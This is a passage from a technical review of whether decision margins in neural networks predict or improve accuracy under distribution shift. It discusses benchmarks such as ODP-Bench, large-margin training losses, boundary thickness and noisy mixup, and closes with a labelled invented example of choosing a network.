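Other methods summarise a network's outputs or hidden features on the target images. MaNo, short for matrix norm, takes a table with one row of predictions per target image, raises the entries to a power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. If p is 2, a row of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.82 to the sum, while a row of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.52. So confident predictions raise the score, just as large logit differences raise an output margin.

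The dispersion score groups the target images by predicted class, finds the centre of each group's hidden features, and averages the distances from these centres to the centre of all the images' features. Suppose two groups of equal size have centres at 3 and −3 along one direction, with the boundary halfway between them. The dispersion score is 3, which is also the average distance to the boundary along that direction. If blur pulls the centres in to 1 and −1, the score and the average distance both fall to 1.

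Neither score is a true margin. MaNo doesn't account for how quickly the logits change, and the dispersion score doesn't use the position of the boundary or the spread within each group.

All such scores can fail when a shortcut feature reverses. In the earlier example with points at y(1, 3), the reversal moves every point to the wrong side of the wide-margin classifier's boundary, so every prediction is wrong. But the points are still 2.53 from the boundary, compared with 3.16 before, so the classifier looks almost as confident.

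### How the methods compare

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these methods on 1,444 networks and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the networks' accuracies. The table shows these correlations for five methods on some of the image datasets. "Agreement" predicts accuracy from how often different networks give the same answer.

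| Shift | Target | ATC | Stability | MaNo | Dispersion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Corruption | ImageNet, most severe level | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Style | ImageNet sketches | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Style | ImageNet renditions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Style | PACS | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
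| Shortcut | Waterbirds | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Shortcut | CelebA faces | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Shortcut | Chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.47 | 0.78 | −0.53 |

ATC, stability and agreement do well on most corruptions and changes of style, but all three fail on shortcuts. Yu and colleagues suggest that the networks are too confident about the affected groups, such as blond men, whom they label as not blond. Each shortcut target contains only one group, so the small range of images might have caused the failures instead. Yu and colleagues checked this by testing the methods on single classes of PACS, where no strong shortcut was involved, and the methods mostly worked well.

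The dispersion score has the highest correlation of all ten methods on the faces and the X-rays. This might mean that hidden features contain information about shortcuts that the outputs don't, which would be encouraging for latent margins. But each shortcut dataset has only 30 networks, made from six combinations of architecture and pretraining with five random seeds each, so the correlation could come largely from differences between the six combinations. On online comments, another dataset with 30 networks, the dispersion score's correlation was −0.85.

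The benchmark does not include source accuracy as a predictor. This omission matters most for ImageNet-V2, which was collected to resemble ImageNet as closely as possible. The correlation there is 0.99 for ATC, which uses source accuracy to set its threshold, but only 0.15 for MaNo and 0.32 for the dispersion score. Source accuracy alone would probably have ranked these networks well, so some of the more elaborate methods may do worse than the simplest baseline.

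Outlier detection is an even less reliable substitute for accuracy, as Rainey and colleagues' radar study showed. Similarly, Vedantam and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could tell source features from target features, and found a correlation with target error of at most about 0.15.

### The missing comparisons

No published study seems to have compared latent margins with any of these predictors on the same networks and shifted data. The 40 measures of Vedantam and colleagues and the ten methods in ODP-Bench don't include margins. Ng and colleagues left them out because such measures apply only when the training and test data match. That is a good reason to doubt the theory behind them, but researchers could still compute margins on source images and compare them with target accuracy.

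The most important comparison is between margins and source accuracy, because both need only source data. It could use Vedantam and colleagues' method to test whether margins improve a prediction based on source error. Comparing margins with ATC, stability and the dispersion score would show how much predictive accuracy a user loses without target images. Every method that clearly improves on source error currently uses target images, so measuring latent margins on those images as well would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the data.

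Much of this would require no new training. Ng and colleagues' image classifiers include networks from the 2020 competition and 216 ResNets from Jiang and colleagues' study, whose hidden margins have already been measured. Yu and colleagues have released their 1,444 networks. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues have source accuracies, margin scores and accuracies on 20 targets for the 138 forgery detectors, so they could compare margins with source accuracy using those numbers. To compare margins with ATC, they would need to run the detectors once more on the target patches.

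## Can margins be used to choose or train a more robust network?

Margins can help someone choose between trained networks, or a network can be trained to have larger margins. Choosing requires only that margins correlate with target accuracy, whereas training for larger margins works only if the margins themselves affect that accuracy. Suppose instance normalisation makes forgery detectors robust and also gives them large margins. An analyst could then use margins to pick a robust detector, but enlarging another detector's margins might not make it more robust.

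Training for larger margins is therefore a stronger test than correlation. Researchers can train the same network with and without a term that enlarges its margins, then compare target accuracy. A gain is convincing if the margins grew, source accuracy stayed about the same, and the term did nothing else that would help with the shift. A failure is harder to interpret, because training a network to increase a measurement can weaken the link between that measurement and other quantities. Ngnawé and colleagues studied 32 adversarially trained networks, and last-layer margins corresponded least closely to input margins in the two trained with methods that directly enlarge the input margin.

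### A loss that enlarges margins

Elsayed and colleagues designed a training loss that penalises every image whose margin is below a chosen value γ. If d is the image's signed margin against a wrong class at some layer, estimated with the linear formula, then

penalty = max(0, γ − d)

With γ = 5, an image at a distance of 7 has no penalty, one at 3 has a penalty of 2, and one misclassified by a distance of 1 has a penalty of 6. The loss adds up these penalties over the chosen layers. At each layer, it uses either the largest of the wrong classes' penalties or their sum. The researchers also included the usual cross-entropy loss with a small weight.

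Computing the exact gradient of this loss would take too much memory, so the weight updates treated the denominator of the linear formula as a constant. This approximation barely changed accuracy on MNIST. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

The loss focuses less on images near the boundary than the formula suggests. For MNIST, the researchers tried γ values of 200 and 1,000. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two images can't be more than √784 = 28 apart in Euclidean distance, so the Euclidean penalty at the input would rarely reach zero and would keep pushing distant images even farther from the boundary. As Mouton points out, the researchers also didn't normalise the margins, so a network could enlarge a hidden margin just by rescaling the layer.

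On MNIST, they applied the loss either to the input alone or to all the hidden layers and the output. On CIFAR-10, they applied it to five evenly spaced layers of a 58-layer residual network, including the input and output. The table shows accuracy in some of their tests.

| Test | Kind of test data | Cross-entropy | Large-margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full training set | Matched | 99.4% | 99.4% |
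| ImageNet, full training set | Matched | 78% | 78% |
| MNIST, 80% of training labels changed at random | Matched images | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, images altered to fool another network | Adversarial | 67% | 90% |
| ImageNet, images altered to fool the network itself | Adversarial | 33% | 44% |

The loss also helped when training data were scarce. With only 68 training digits, the best large-margin network was about 3.7 points ahead of the one trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the lead was 2.5 points with 5% or 1% of the training images. On MNIST, applying the loss to the hidden layers and output worked better than applying it to the input alone. Adversarial training, which also tends to enlarge input margins, did not help with scarce data or wrong labels.

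The result for wrong labels fits Mouton's finding that mislabelled training images reduce the margins of correctly labelled images in the same network. A loss that requires wide margins may make it harder for a network to bend its boundary around each mislabelled image.

None of the tests in the table involves the kinds of shift this hypothesis concerns. Images altered to fool one network are a fixed test set for another, so they are closer to a shift than a direct attack is, but they are still not ordinary corruption. The only real shift tested was Gaussian noise on MNIST digits, where Elsayed and colleagues report that large-margin training helped. This supports the hypothesis, but only for mild corruption of simple images.

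### Disturbing every layer during training

Wei and Ma also derived a training method from their all-layer margin. For each batch of images, the method finds the small disturbances to the activations that would raise the loss fastest, applies them at many layers at once, and updates the weights to reduce the loss under them. It resembles adversarial training, except that it disturbs hidden layers instead of the image.

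The general method can refine the disturbances over several steps, with a penalty on their size. The experiments used a single step from zero, where the penalty has no effect, so each disturbance was 0.01 times the gradient of the loss. This gradient is close to zero for an image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty, so the method mostly disturbs the less certain images. That matches the theory, in which small margins dominate the error bound.

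The table shows the error of a 28-layer residual network on matched data.

| Training data | Ordinary training | All-layer margin training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, without cropped or flipped copies | 8.28% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 8.17% | 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.85% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100, without cropped or flipped copies | 30.04% | 24.67% |

A 16-layer version also improved in all five settings. Each figure is the lowest validation error during a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain improvements in all ten comparisons. Dropout, which disturbs hidden layers at random, didn't give the same improvement, so choosing the disturbances by their effect on the loss seems to matter.

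When Wei and Ma combined the method with adversarial training, error on attacked CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 45.47% to 42.38%. They didn't include corrupted or restyled images in these comparisons, so they showed gains only on attacked images and on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

### Do these methods improve ordinary accuracy?

Mouton was more sceptical of methods that maximise input or hidden margins, writing that they "have not resulted in improved generalization", by which he means accuracy on matched data. He cites the large-margin loss, which maximises hidden margins, and DyART, which maximises input margins.

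Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced DyART in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They examined single steps of adversarial training in two partly trained networks and found that the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images that were already close to it. DyART therefore prioritizes increasing small margins. An image with margin R adds e^(−αR)/α to the loss, or nothing if R is above a threshold. If α is 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is about 15 times as large for an image with a margin of 0.1 as for one with a margin of 1.

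Their aim was to resist attacks, which often lowers ordinary accuracy. For example, an adversarially trained network in the boundary-thickness study described below scored 57.6% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, about 20 points less than an ordinarily trained one. Results from methods built to resist attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether larger margins can improve ordinary accuracy. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared DyART with the large-margin loss by adding parts of DyART to that loss one at a time. They too studied only input margins and attacks.

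The large-margin loss supports Mouton's conclusion when the training set is complete and correctly labelled, since accuracy was the same with and without the loss. But his conclusion is too broad. The loss improved accuracy on matched test images when training data were scarce or mislabelled, and Mouton mentions the exception for wrong labels in an earlier chapter. The all-layer method improved accuracy even with full, clean training sets, although it enlarges a different margin from the two he discusses. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) also attributes its higher ordinary accuracy to large input margins.

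### Thick boundaries and corrupted photographs

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, tested a related quantity on a real shift. Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's probabilities change between two classes. To compute it, they drew a line from a training image x to an altered copy x′ that the network assigned to another class:

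thickness = average of ‖x − x′‖ × (share of the line where α < p₁ − p₂ < β)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the classes it predicts at the two ends of the line. Usually α is 0 and β is 0.75. The line runs through pixel space, so this is not a measurement in latent space.

The definition also allows other pairs of images. Suppose images of a cat and a dog are 10 apart, and p₁ − p₂ falls evenly from 1 at the cat to −1 at the dog. This difference is between 0 and 0.75 for 37.5% of the way, so the thickness is 3.75. If the probabilities instead jump from one class to the other at the midpoint, the thickness is almost zero, even though the boundary is still 5 from the cat.

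Thickness can therefore change when the margin doesn't. Halving all the logits of a two-class network makes its probabilities change more gradually, which thickens the boundary, but it doesn't change how the network classifies any image. So thickness by itself can't make a network accurate on shifted data, though it may still be a useful sign of robustness among networks with similar training.

Yang and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay, with weight decay, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and the highest accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption, while training without weight decay gave the thinnest and the lowest accuracy. In a separate comparison of adversarially trained networks, boundary thickness tracked accuracy under attack, but the average input margin did not.

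They then tried to thicken the boundary further with noisy mixup. This method sometimes replaces one of the two images in a blend with pure noise and gives the noise its own class, "none". The table shows average accuracy over three runs of an 18-layer residual network. The gap is the difference between the first two rows of figures for each dataset.

| Dataset | Test images | Mixup | Noisy mixup |
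|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gap (points) | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unaltered | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gap (points) | 27.0 | 19.7 |

Noisy mixup clearly helped on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5.1 points and lowered it on unaltered ones by 1.6. On CIFAR-100, the gap between accuracy on unaltered and corrupted images shrank by 7.3 points, but 6.1 of those came from lower accuracy on unaltered images.

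The thicker boundary may not explain the gain. Noisy mixup trains on images mixed with noise, and noise is one of the types of corruption in the test, so the network might learn to handle noise directly, whatever happens to its boundary. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the gain extends to blur and fog, or by thickening the boundary equally without using noise.

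### Choosing the directions to protect

A training method may also enlarge margins in directions in which the shift doesn't move the inputs. *The Matching Principle* (2026) argues that a training penalty has to cover the directions in which inputs will move after deployment, such as a change of stain on a microscope slide that doesn't affect the diagnosis. It proves this in a linear setting. Noisy mixup is consistent with this argument, because training with noise protects against noise in testing.

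By the same argument, a penalty on the distance to the nearest boundary point may increase the margin in the wrong direction. Mouton suggests training for constrained margins instead. This might improve accuracy on matched data, but on shifted data it would have the same weakness that constrained margins have as predictors.

Other recent work changes training in ways that could affect latent margins. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) finds that the first layers become robust to corruption early in training but later become less so. It proposes ways to preserve the early state and reports better results than competing methods. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that face unfamiliar visual distractions and measures how far the distractions move the average representation, which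 is close to the displacement that a margin has to exceed. Researchers would need to measure margins too before attributing better accuracy from either approach to them.

### A procedure for choosing a network

For now, margins are easier to use for choosing a network than for training one. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues advise choosing the detector with the largest margins, but a careful user would need a stricter rule:

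1. Train several networks and keep those whose source accuracy is within about one point of the best.
2. Fix the layers, the normalisation and the summary statistic before looking at any target results.
3. Compute the margins on held-out source images as well as training images, and keep the negative margins of misclassified images.
4. Choose the network with the highest score on the held-out images, and note which one source accuracy would have chosen.
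5. Compare the target accuracy of the two choices on shifts that had no role in designing the rule.

The one-point limit is there because a half-point difference in source accuracy on 7,000 test images could easily be due to chance. Margins are then used only to choose between networks with similar source accuracy.

Held-out images matter because the displacement argument concerns new source images. If a network classifies every training image correctly but only 84% of new ones, all its training margins are positive but 16% of its held-out margins are negative. Measuring held-out margins in the forgery study needs no extra data, because Simon de Kergunic and colleagues set aside 40% of their source patches for validation and testing.

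No choice of layer is safe for every network, but the first and last layers are the natural ones for a forgery detector like theirs. The first quartile is a reasonable statistic because it describes images fairly close to the boundary, where the linear formula is most accurate. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, so step 5 is essential.

The possible benefit is also limited. The three forgery detectors that differed only in their seed had an average target accuracy of 70.7%, and the best reached 74%, so a perfect rule would gain only 3.3 points over a random choice. One successful choice would be weak evidence that a rule works. A proper test would train dozens of networks, repeatedly draw small groups from them, and compare the average target accuracy of the networks that each rule picks.

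### An invented example

The four networks in this table are invented. Each margin score is the first quartile of a network's normalised margins at one layer. The images in the first target are strongly compressed, and in the second target a shortcut feature's correlation with the label is reversed.

| Network | Source accuracy | Score, training images | Score, held-out images | Accuracy after compression | Accuracy after shortcut reversal |
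|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.2% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 78% | 52% |
| B | 84.0% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 75% | 60% |
| C | 83.9% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 70% | 66% |
| D | 84.5% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 73% | 63% |

All four networks are within a point of the best source accuracy, so all stay in the comparison. A has the best held-out score, so the margin rule selects it over D, which has the best source accuracy. After compression, A is right on 78% of images and D on 73%, a gain of 5 points for the margin rule. The held-out scores also rank all four networks in order of their accuracy after compression.

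Anyone choosing a network by its training score would have picked C, which performed worst under compression. C has memorised its training images, which are far from the decision boundary, but new images from the same source are much closer to it.

When the shortcut reverses, the held-out scores rank the networks in reverse order of accuracy. A has wide margins because it relies heavily on the shortcut, and its accuracy falls to 52%, 11 points below D's.

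The better rule depends on how likely each shift is. If p is the probability of compression and the only alternative is the reversed shortcut, A has the higher expected accuracy when

78p + 52(1 − p) > 73p + 63(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 11/16, or about 69%. If the two shifts seem equally likely, D is the better choice, with an expected accuracy of 68% compared with 65% for A.
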